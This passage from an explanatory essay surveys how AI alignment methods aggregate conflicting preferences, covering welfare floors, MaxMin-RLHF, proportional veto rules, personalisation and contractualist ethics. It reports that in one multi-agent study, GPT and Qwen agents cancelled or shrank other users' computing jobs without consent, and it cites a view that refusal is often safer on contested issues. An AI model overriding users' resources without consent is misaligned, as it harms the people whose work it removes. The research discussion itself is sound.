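Wojtowicz and colleagues used four datasets and report the most detailed results for the chatbot comparisons in Community Alignment, which had 2,387 annotators. Ordinary RLHF, a random dictatorship and maximising total welfare all left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. With welfare floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose.

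A small number of annotators accounted for most of this loss. When the researchers removed one of them from the data, that person's floor disappeared and everyone else did better. The majority therefore has a reason to keep such people out of the data, and a floor doesn't protect anyone the designer leaves out.

The results also give an upper bound on the total welfare lost by guaranteeing everyone at least the welfare they would get under a random dictatorship. A random dictatorship meets this floor by definition, so the best model that meets it loses no more than the random dictatorship does. The random dictatorship lost 15.7% of the achievable total in the kidney data, 26.0% in Community Alignment, 31.0% in the food donation data and 41.8% in the trolley problem data.

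For people who think such losses are too large, Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a "public spirit" constraint, under which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. If the plain dish is the starting point, switching to the nut dish raises the average rating by 1.5 and lowers the allergic diner's by 6. The constraint allows the switch only if the diner is expected to care at least four times as much about the average gain as about their own loss. Another constraint limits how much the rest of the group may lose by accommodating any one person.

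All of these guarantees apply to estimated preferences. In the kidney data, the estimates correctly predicted 87.8% of the choices held back for testing. The figure was 74.5% for Community Alignment and only 60.1% for the trolley problems, where a coin toss would get 50%. A person whose estimated welfare is above the floor may therefore actually be below it. And if no comparison in the data involved nuts, a floor can't protect the allergic diner from them.

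Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the floors gives a designer power over other people's welfare. They reply that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm through its choice of labellers, and that floors at least make the distribution visible. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks RLHF is neutral, but they leave open who should set the floors.

### When the average hides a disaster

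Harm-bounded alignment sets a floor on a person's average welfare across all questions. The tenth user reaches 0 only because the detailed replies make up for the unwanted jokes. This offsetting may be acceptable for jokes, but other harms are harder to offset.

Suppose the ten diners eat together every week and the assistant must give each of them an average rating of at least 3. The best plan is to order the meat dish on 60% of evenings and the nut dish on the other 40%, which gives an average total of 72.6 points, compared with 60 for the plain dish. The allergic diner rates the meat dish 5 and the nut dish 0, which averages exactly 3, so the plan meets the requirement even though the nut dish could put that diner in hospital.

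A floor applied on every occasion would prevent this, but setting it at 3 would mean plain food every week. A more precise solution is to make the dangerous ingredient one of the features and require its entry in the impact vector to be as low as possible. The model can meet that requirement only by avoiding the ingredient whenever it has a choice. This constraint works like the rights discussed earlier that allow no trade-offs, and it requires the designer to know about the danger in advance.

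### Protecting the worst-off group

An earlier method protects groups of annotators. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the least-misery rule to them in two stages:

1. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It retrains each reward model on its own annotators, then repeats the assignment until the groups are stable.
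2. It trains the language model in rounds. In each round it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

To show the need for this, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% and 42%, so its predictions for the minority were worse than guessing.

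They then compared the trained language models with the model they had started from, using GPT-4 as the judge. In one pair of groups, responses from MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained with a single reward on data split ten to one between the groups won 55% and 45%. Because MaxMin-RLHF had learned from equal numbers of both groups, the fairer comparison is with a single-reward model trained on equal numbers, which won 56% and 52%. By that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF still helped the second group, but by 8 points instead of 15. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, so the experiment does not show how well the method sorts real people, whose tastes rarely fall into two neat groups.

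Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF serves small minorities poorly, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. They trained models to write film reviews for a majority that liked short texts and a minority that mainly liked positive ones. As the minority shrank from 20% of the data to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 to 0.590. With perfect knowledge of both groups' tastes, the score would have been 0.808. Their own method uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. Under this method, the minority scored 0.725 at 20% of the data and 0.687 at 1%. In a test on maths problems, the method also did better for minorities of up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. Pooling data therefore seems to help most when a group is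 too small to supply enough of its own.

Concentrating on the worst-off group may not be the best way to help it. In an experiment on opinions from different countries, *APPA* (2026) reports that training only on the lowest group's reward left the worst-served group with a lower score than continually adjusting every group's weight did. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that the choice of weights also matters when developers decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Maximising average welfare can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum even when the budget could bring every group up to it.

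None of these methods guarantees anything to an individual, because a group's average can be high while one member fares terribly. Suppose MaxMin-RLHF sorts the ten diners into two groups. If the allergic diner joins the vegetarians, their group's average ratings are 2.75 for the meat dish, 6.75 for the nut dish and 6 for the plain one, while the meat-eaters' are 10, 8 and 6. The method picks the nut dish because its lower group average, 6.75, is the highest of the three. If the allergic diner joins the meat-eaters instead, the lower group averages are 2, 6.9 and 6, so the method picks the nut dish again. It picks the plain dish only if the allergic diner forms a group of one.

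### Vetoes that grow with a group's size

Floors and group averages both require comparable ratings, but a veto needs only rankings and a rule about who may block what. If every person could block any option, nothing controversial would pass. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group a share of the vetoes in proportion to its size.

Suppose removing a dish takes one token, and ten diners choosing among three dishes equally share slightly less than three tokens. Each diner has just under 0.3 of a token. Together they can't remove all three dishes, so at least one remains. Three diners have less than 0.9 of a token between them, which is too little to remove a dish. Four diners can remove one dish, and seven can remove two.

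*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) gives the general definition of the proportional veto core, the set of options that no coalition blocks. A coalition blocks an option if the options that all its members prefer to it make up a share of all options greater than 1 minus the coalition's share of the people. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

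Without the condition that all members prefer the *same* options, vetoes can block every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger veto that requires only that each member prefer enough options, even if members prefer different ones. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. The first person alone blocks c and the second alone blocks a. Together they block b, the only remaining option, because each of them prefers another option to it.

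With three dishes, a coalition needs more than a third of the people to block even the dish that all its members like least. The allergic diner has only a tenth of the votes, so they can't block any dish alone. The vegetarians wouldn't help block the nut dish, because it is their favourite. The nut dish is not in the core at this table, but only because the six meat-eaters and the allergic diner all prefer meat to nuts. If the meat-eaters preferred nuts to meat, nobody could stop the group from ordering the nut dish.

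A longer menu gives each person more vetoes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) sets out Moulin's formula, by which x people out of n can block ⌈xm/n − 1⌉ of m options (the brackets mean rounding up). One diner in a group of ten can block one dish on a menu of 11 to 20, and two on a menu of 30. If five of the 30 dishes contain nuts, a diner with a nut allergy can block only two of them, leaving three available. Someone who merely dislikes coriander gets as many vetoes as someone with an allergy, because the formula depends on the numbers of people and options, not on how bad the outcome would be.

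Stronger vetoes can also conflict with average welfare. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of voting rules that balance protection for minorities against low distortion, partly by giving more weight to options that many people rank among their top k.

### Collective consent

Awkwardly, majorities can use the proportional veto core too. At the shared table, the six meat-eaters all prefer both other dishes to the plain one, so they can block it even though they rate it 6 and have no serious objection to it. The nut dish is also blocked, so only the meat dish remains.

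Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapted the core to prevent this. They ask which options a society should consent to at all, leaving the choice among those options for later. Each person ranks the options and also marks which of them are acceptable. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for blocking an option:

- **Insufficient support:** too few people accept it. The designer sets the threshold, which might be 40% in one setting and 90% in another.
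- **Disproportionate cost to a minority:** a united group objects to it strongly enough for the group's size.
- **A decisively better alternative:** for example, everyone accepts some other option, while some people reject this one.

The Disapproval Veto Core is a proposed rule for protecting minorities. It works like Moulin's core, except that people cannot help block an option they accept. Suppose the diners accept any dish they rate 5 or higher. The meat-eaters accept all three dishes, so they can no longer block the plain one. But the three vegetarians are too few to block the meat dish, and the allergic diner still has too little veto power to block the nut dish, so the rule allows all three.

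The Disapproval Veto Core can also allow an option that almost nobody accepts, if its opponents don't agree on what would be better. Doubling everyone's veto power would ensure that at least half the people accept every surviving option, but it would also double the power of small groups. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core is a compromise that compares a coalition's size with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole population.

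| Coalition's share of the people | Options it can block: Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The figures assume that everyone outside the coalition accepts the options it wants to block. Under the approval-weighted version, a coalition can block an option if the ratio of its members to the people who accept the option is more than a third. The three vegetarians can block the meat dish, which seven people accept, because the ratio is 43%. The allergic diner still cannot block the nut dish, which nine people accept, because the ratio is 11%.

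The third reason for blocking finally rules out the nut dish. Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs, counting the people who accept one and reject the other, and those who reject both but prefer one. The disapproval Smith set is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Nine diners accept both dishes, so they aren't counted. The allergic diner accepts only the plain dish, so it wins 1 to 0. Applying this test after the approval-weighted core leaves only the plain dish.

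The diner keeps that protection only as long as hardly anyone minds the plain dish. If two meat-eaters decide that it is unacceptable, the nut dish beats it by 2 to 1 and becomes the only dish the group consents to.

People can also lie about what they accept, though Dong and colleagues assume they do not. Suppose all six meat-eaters claim only meat is acceptable. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, they can then block the plain dish, and with the allergic diner's honest support they can also block the nut dish. The group then eats meat, as the meat-eaters wanted.

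This lie makes the approval-weighted version block all three dishes. The rule can also produce an empty set when everyone is honest. Suppose ten diners are choosing among eleven dishes. Each diner rejects a different one of the first ten and ranks it last, which blocks it. The eleventh fails because nobody accepts it. No dish is left, although nine of the ten diners accept each of the first ten. Dong and colleagues treat an empty set as a legitimate result. That makes sense for an AI system that can decline to act, but not for a group that has to choose a dish.

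### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared these rules on five datasets:

- In CoVal, annotators ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag responses as unacceptable.
- The political data come from nine surveys of voters.
- The kidney data combine the preferences of 301 people with randomly generated patients.
- The Moral Machine data treat 137 countries as voters on randomly generated policies for driverless cars.
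- The synthetic data consist of 600 computer-generated elections.

The table shows how often two of the rules allowed an option that they arguably should not have.

| Dataset | Elections | Disapproval Veto Core allowed an option that under half accepted | Simple majority threshold allowed an option that a coalition should have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |
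| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Protecting minorities evidently doesn't ensure broad support. In a typical political election, the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core allowed was acceptable to only 4% of voters. The majority threshold had the opposite weakness in the CoVal and kidney data. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both failures, but its definition guarantees that. The experiments therefore show how often the simpler rules fail, but they don't test whether the three principles are the right ones.

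The approval-weighted core failed the third principle. In 175 of the CoVal elections, everyone accepted at least one response, but in 132 of these the rule also allowed responses that somebody had rejected. Adding the disapproval Smith set removed all such cases but left far fewer options, often only one of the 100 patients in the kidney data.

The Moral Machine results provide little information about individuals because each country counts as a single voter, with one set of preferences estimated from all its participants. People who disagree with most of their compatriots therefore have no vote of their own.

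The CoVal results are closer to the decisions that chatbot developers face. With four responses to choose from, a group must include more than a fifth of the annotators to block the response it likes least, even under the approval-weighted core. A response that seriously harms 5% of readers would therefore pass, unless a clearly better one is available. In 144 of the 319 elections, no response was acceptable to everyone.

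## Separate answers, taking turns and asking the group

Floors and vetoes restrict what a group may choose, but everyone still gets the same option, which is often unnecessary. Ten people at separate tables can order ten different dishes, and a group that eats together every week can order something different each time. If the group needs one dish tonight, the assistant can ask its members how they want to settle their disagreement instead of settling it for them.

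### Learning one person's tastes from a few choices

A chatbot that talks to one user at a time can give each user a different answer if it has information about their preferences. Few people will answer hundreds of questions about their tastes, so a personalised reward model combines a few of a user's choices with patterns learned from other people.

One way to do this is to start from known types of people. Suppose an assistant has learned from earlier parties that 60% of diners have the same tastes as the meat-eaters at the shared table, 30% the same as the vegetarians and 10% the same as the person with the allergy. A new diner, eating alone, chooses the plain dish over the meat dish.

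1. No meat-eater would make this choice, so the diner is a vegetarian with a probability of 75% and has the allergy with a probability of 25%.
2. Averaging the ratings of these two types gives 6.75 for the nut dish, 6 for the plain dish and 2.75 for the meat dish.
3. The assistant recommends the nut dish.

A choice between the nut dish and the plain dish would have revealed the allergy at once, because only the allergic type prefers the plain one. With so few examples, it matters a great deal which comparisons the assistant asks about. People's real choices are less consistent than these, so each one makes some types less likely without ruling them out.

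Other methods describe a person by weights on a list of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for the annotators in Community Alignment, estimating each person's weights on 15 features from that person's own choices. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of social choice and alignment that the time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

All these methods ask fewer questions by assuming that new users differ from one another in the same ways as earlier users did. If nobody with a nut allergy had been at the earlier parties, the assistant would have mistaken the new diner for a vegetarian. More examples would eventually show that this was wrong, but a model with no feature for nuts still could not represent the reason.

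### Limits on personalisation

Personalised answers work best when the user bears most of the consequences, as with a film to watch alone or a chatbot's tone. They work less well when the user's preference is about somebody else. In the earlier flat-sharing example, a model trained on everyone's pooled choices almost never picked the applicant with the foreign name. If the service instead learned each user's habits separately, the applicant would be picked 30% of the time. That is far better, but the service would still help four users in ten discriminate.

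Personalisation may also harm the user. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. They propose a small set of models shared by all users instead of one model per user. They did not test whether this reduces polarisation, and a user who picks the same model every time would still get only one point of view.

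Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from representing disagreement. A system could predict every user's opinion correctly and never tell any of them that other people think differently. On a contested question, it may be more useful to offer a slate of several answers side by side. In their example, the question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and a good slate might include expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping things as they are. Producing many different answers is not enough, because a long list can still leave out a position that people hold or include one that nobody holds.

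Slates suit advice, brainstorming and policy debates, where the reader decides later. Even with a slate, the city must adopt one policy for its streets, and everyone will live with it.

### One agent per person or one for the group

Personalisation also isn't enough when ten people share a dish. Even if each diner had an assistant that knew their tastes perfectly, the group would still need a way to choose. The assistants could try to reach an agreement among themselves, as software agents acting for different people increasingly have to do.

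*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well it works in 77 scenarios where several users drew on a scarce resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the four settings.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus / Sonnet) |
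|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for software changes before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 people filled a shared food order or booked a trip together. One of them made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

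The separate agents almost always passed the request on. But in 33 to 53% of cases, depending on the model, the ordering agent placed the order before it received the message. The order then met the request only 19 to 36% of the time. Even when the agent had the message, the order met the request only 56 to 68% of the time. In most runs, at least one agent changed the order in a way that contradicted the request, for example by removing the item.

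Simple rules prevented many of the failures. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the ordering agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the separate agents' success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinator's. The separate agents therefore failed mostly because they coordinated poorly, which better procedures can fix. But when strangers' agents share a workspace, there may be nobody to impose such procedures.

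The coordinator's high scores don't prove that it treated people fairly. In the computing setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, because the score measured total value. A coordinator must also decide whose job to run first, so it needs an aggregation rule, just as an assistant ordering dinner for a group does.

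### Taking turns and drawing lots

A group that meets often can let its members take turns. If each person chooses once over ten dinners, the group would eat meat six times, nuts three times and the plain dish once. Under a random dictatorship, the group instead picks one person at random before each dinner to choose the dish, which gives the dishes chances of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Average rating | Meat every time | Random dictatorship | Random dictatorship without the nut dish |
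|---|---|---|---|
| Each meat-eater | 10 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Each vegetarian | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Person with the allergy | 5 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Total for the group | 71 | 71.1 | 66.6 |

The vegetarians do much better under the draw than under majority rule, and the total hardly changes. The person with the allergy does worse because three dinners in ten now contain nuts, even though they choose one dinner in ten, their proportional share. Proportionality gives people a fair share of the choices but doesn't limit what others can choose for them. A low welfare floor would remove the nut dish before the draw, as in the last column, and the vegetarians would then choose the plain dish when drawn.

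A rota and a draw give the same averages, but a rota is predictable, so the person with the allergy could stay at home on the three nut evenings. Rotas suit decisions that recur and matter about equally each time, such as the music in a shared office. A draw also works for a one-off decision, but then most of the people who disagree with the result get nothing. Neither suits decisions where one bad outcome could cause lasting harm.

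### Why nobody gains by lying in a draw

Under the sum rule, people can gain by exaggerating. If one meat-eater claims to rate the nut dish 3 instead of 8, its total falls from 75 to 70 and the meat dish wins with 71.

The same lie doesn't help in a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain this with a general result. Any procedure in which nobody can gain by lying in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on what the others report, then gives them their favourite item from it. In the draw, the other nine people fix 90% of the chances. A vegetarian decides only where the remaining 10% goes, and answering honestly gives it to the dish they like best. If they named the plain dish instead, their average rating would drop from 4.5 to 4.2. Lying doesn't help even if some people are more likely to be selected than others, as long as their chances don't depend on what they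 report.

People can't sway the draw by exaggerating, because it ignores how strongly they feel, but this also means it can waste a lot of welfare. Suppose a hundred people choose between X and Y. Ninety-nine get 1 point more from X, while the last person gets 1,000 points more from Y. Y is better by 901 points in total, but the draw picks X 99% of the time, so on average it does far worse than a coin toss. If the last person's stake rose to a million points, the chances would stay the same and the expected loss would grow about a thousandfold, so the loss has no upper limit.

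Actual losses can be much smaller, as in the kidney and food donation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. The people in those data mostly agreed about what mattered but differed in how much it mattered, so a randomly chosen person's answer was often acceptable to the rest. When people's choices had almost no random error, drawing a person at random also spread welfare more evenly than ordinary RLHF or maximising total welfare did. Designers don't have to hold a draw, since they can usually build one model whose varied answers give everyone the same expected welfare.

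### Proportional answers from pooled data

To hold a draw, a designer needs to know each person's favourite, but pooled preference data record only how often one option beats another. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, developed a method that works from those percentages:

1. For each option, find its worst result in any comparison. At the shared table, this is 60% for the meat dish (against the plain dish), 30% for the nut dish (against meat) and 10% for the plain dish (against nuts).
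2. Treat this figure as an upper limit on how many people have the option as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite it is would choose it in every comparison, including the one it did worst in.
3. Recommend the options with probabilities proportional to these limits.

The three limits happen to add up to 100%, so the method gives exactly the same chances as the random dictatorship without using information about who prefers what.

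The method can't always give each person's favourite its proportional share, because it uses only comparisons between pairs of options. Suppose half of a group ranks three dishes A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie. Every comparison would also be a tie if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, although A would then be nobody's favourite instead of half the group's. Because the comparisons are identical, the method serves each dish a third of the time in both cases, and a dish that is the favourite of half the people gets only two thirds of its proportional share. No other method using only these comparisons can guarantee more, because any two of the three dishes might be the favourites, and at least one dish must have a chance of a third or less. With m options, no such method can guarantee every favourite more than 2/m of its proportional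 share.

Kim and colleagues also proved a limit on manipulation. A group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise the chance of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by lying. This protection is much weaker than that of a real draw. At the shared table, the vegetarians can get meat less often by lying, though they cannot get nuts more often. If all three falsely rank the plain dish first and the nut dish second, the method picks meat 46% of the time, nuts 23% and the plain dish 31%. Their average rating rises from 4.5 to 4.8.

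In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF picked films that beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but it left some people's favourites with no chance of being picked. The proportional method's picks won 60% of such comparisons, but every favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share. Designers can adjust one setting to get a result between these two.

Results for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less encouraging. When Kim and colleagues used a proportional method to train it on simulated people's favourite colours, the worst-served colour got only 9% of its share, compared with almost none under direct preference optimisation. For preferences about the style of an answer, the worst-served preference got 50% of its share with the proportional method and 38% with direct preference optimisation. Such methods suit systems that answer similar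 requests many times and where varied output is welcome, such as film recommenders.

### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues propose another way to preserve disagreement in pooled data, using a small set of shared reward models, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. At the shared table, three reward models that rank the dishes like the meat-eaters, the vegetarians and the person with the allergy, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, would be perfectly calibrated.

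Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed depends on the error a designer will tolerate, not on the number of people. Their training method adds one model at a time. It fits the first model to the shares of votes and each later one to the errors that remain, and it readjusts all the weights after each addition.

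They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of human labels. In many cases, a set of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always takes one side could. If people split 70 to 30, such a model predicts 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.09. This standard is easy to beat because an ordinary reward model can also predict 70%, and the comparison doesn't show that a set would do better than an ordinary reward model.

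A chatbot can show one answer from each model in the set as a slate, let users choose the model that suits them, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues recommend slates for open-ended advice and random draws for creative work. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than either, though they warn that an apparently neutral answer can hide a biased framing.

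Because the method matches only pairs, it shares a weakness with the proportional one. In the example where every comparison was a tie, half the group might rank the dishes B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A set of two models that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A would be perfectly calibrated, but neither model would put B first, although half the people do.

Halpern and colleagues also worry about reward models that reflect extreme views, and show that designers can remove them with a limited loss of calibration. They measure how often each reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair of responses. At the shared table, this is 27% for the meat-eaters' model, 47% for the vegetarians' and 60% for the allergic diner's. The strictest cut-off their theorem covers removes every model that disagrees more than twice as often as the best one, which here removes the allergic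 diner's model. The measure only detects how unusual a preference is, so it can't distinguish an allergy from a taste for cruelty.

### Language models as group recommenders

People can also skip these methods, paste everyone's ratings into a chatbot and ask what the group should do. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) investigated which rules language models follow when they combine ratings. They gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 imaginary groups of four people and asked each model for a list of ten items and an explanation.

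Three of the models mostly produced lists closest to the sum rule's. The fourth, Gemma 3, came closest to a rule that picks the items with the highest rating from any one person, however much the others dislike them. This evidence is fairly weak, because the rules often produce similar lists. With 25 items to choose from, the first three models' lists scored about 0.9 for similarity to the sum rule's list, but also about 0.8 for similarity to the least misery list. Random lists scored 0.67.

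The explanations did little to clarify how the models reached their recommendations. With 25 items, 76% of Llama 3.1's explanations cited popularity without defining it, for example by saying that the model had recommended "the most popular items". With 75 items, 75% of its explanations mentioned similarity between users or items, and 64% of those from another model, Mistral NeMo, mentioned diversity, although nobody had asked for either. A vegetarian who reads that the meat dish was popular cannot tell whether the model added up ratings, counted votes or did something else, and so has no clear rule to object to.

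Naming the rule in the prompt helps only if the model can apply it. In the test described earlier, where small models became less accurate beyond about 100 ratings, Waterschoot and colleagues found that the models applied least misery correctly 58% of the time, less often than any other rule. With 400 ratings, the best model was right 40% of the time when the prompt listed the ratings by item, but only 16% when it listed them by person. Three solved examples raised its accuracy on large groups from 57% to 85%. A few lines of code can apply any of these rules without error, so a chatbot that has to use one should run the code.

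Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, used language models to choose the rule instead. They trained two models to predict how people would judge the fairness, satisfaction and consensus of a group recommendation, then used the predictions to select a rule for each group, such as a group with a lone dissenter. In a study with 284 people, this approach received the highest scores for satisfaction and consensus. It could be useful when stakes are low and the group doesn't want to discuss voting rules, but it means the models' predictions determine whose preferences give way.

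### Who chooses the rule

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, examined whether models take that decision without being asked. Du used 2,000 profiles in which two people had rated five options, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. In 1,200 of them, the sum rule and the least-misery rule select different options. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, received every profile under three conditions:

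- **Nobody had said who chooses the rule.** In 93 to 98% of the conflicts, the models went ahead and recommended one option.
- **The user kept the choice.** The prompt told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and to consult the user if reasonable approaches disagreed. GPT recommended an option in one of the 1,200 conflicts, and the other two models never did. Almost every time, they explained which option each approach would favour and asked the user to choose.
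- **The user delegated the choice.** All three models always recommended an option.

The second result shows that the models can recognise such a conflict and explain it clearly. But the prompt had told them to consult the user, an instruction few real users would think to include. The first condition is closer to ordinary use, and in that condition the models seldom mentioned that they had a choice to make.

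Du also recorded which options the models chose in the conflicts. The table shows how often they chose the sum rule's option. Nearly all their other choices matched the least misery rule.

| Model | Random ratings: nobody had said | Random ratings: delegated | Film ratings: nobody had said | Film ratings: delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 53% | 27% | 41% |
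| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

When Du told the models which rule to use, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials, so an inability to calculate does not explain these differences, although each trial involved only ten ratings. The models also don't seem to have fixed rules of their own. When Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%. A group that lets a chatbot choose dinner may therefore get a different answer if it switches chatbots or asks again.

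An assistant could be designed to ask whenever reasonable rules disagree, but it could ask too often. When the user had kept the choice, Qwen failed to recommend an option in 17% of the cases where both people had the *same* favourite. Asking takes time, so it suits small groups and decisions worth a short discussion. A chatbot with millions of users can't consult them all before each reply.

It also matters whom the assistant asks. In Du's experiment, the model consulted only the user, who was one of the two people affected. In one profile, the user rated option C 1 and option D 4, while the other person rated them 9 and 4. The sum rule selects C and least misery selects D. A user who is told this has an obvious reason to choose least misery, and the other person has as much reason to object. The assistant should ask both people which rule to use, preferably before either knows which option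 each rule would select. They may still disagree, but they will know that their disagreement is about the rule.

The assistant can also ask people to explain their ratings. If it asks why one diner gave the nut dish a 0, it learns about the allergy, and the other nine may well decide to order something else.

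## What each person could accept

If the other nine diners give up the nut dish once they hear about the allergy, they still like it as much as before, but each accepts that the tenth person has a better reason than they do. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based his theory of right and wrong, contractualism, on this idea. The theory holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

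The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains how to test a principle. A person may object that it burdens them, but must withdraw the objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so a group cannot add its members' complaints together.

Suppose the principle is that groups should order the dish with the highest total rating. The allergic diner objects, because they would either have a reaction or go without dinner. The alternative is never to order a shared dish that would make someone at the table ill. Each vegetarian would then get a dish they rate 6 instead of 9, or 2 if the group orders meat. None of the nine has as serious a complaint as the allergic diner, so they can't reasonably reject the alternative, even though there are nine of them.

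People can also object to how a principle treats them. Suppose a lawn survives as long as 90% of people keep off it, and a rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. Others can reject this rule even if the alternative is that nobody walks on the lawn. Similarly, a vegetarian who believes eating meat is wrong may have a more serious objection to the meat dish than a rating of 2 suggests.

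### Many small gains against one grave loss

Bertram (2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait.

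Suppose the interruption lowers each viewer's welfare by 1 point, and waiting lowers Jones's by 100,000. The sum rule then leaves Jones in pain if more than 100,000 people are watching. For a contractualist, the size of the audience is irrelevant, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's. Bertram jokes that the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. Most people would probably rescue Jones, but the example doesn't persuade anyone who wouldn't.

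Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, rejects adding up different people's suffering. He argues that if many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, describes Taurek's main example, in which a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would perhaps toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. That saves three people on average, whereas giving the drug to the five always saves five. Someone who refuses to add up suffering may still prefer to save the five on grounds of fairness, since the drug then benefits five of the six people instead of one.

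Taurek also denies that we must always help the person with the most to lose. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) summarises his argument, which concerns a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. The person about to lose an arm would be allowed to save it rather than the stranger's life. Our obligation must be the same as that person's, so we can't be obliged to save the life.

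Parfit asks whether we differ from the person whose arm is at risk. One plausible difference is that people may give special weight to their own bodies, while a bystander has no such stake. An assistant that recommends dishes is in the bystander's position. Taurek's argument would not apply to the nut dish anyway, because the other diners are not allowed to put a tastier dinner before someone's health.

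### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation counts smaller claims only if they are serious enough compared with the largest one. It can therefore favour saving a million people from paralysis over saving one from death, which would be ruled out if numbers never mattered. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) traces one version of this view to the philosopher Frances Kamm, whose Principle of Irrelevant Utilities excludes gains that are trivial next to what others stand to lose. For example, if we can save only one of two dying people, we shouldn't choose one because saving that person would also cure a third person's sore throat.

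Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a more precise version:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

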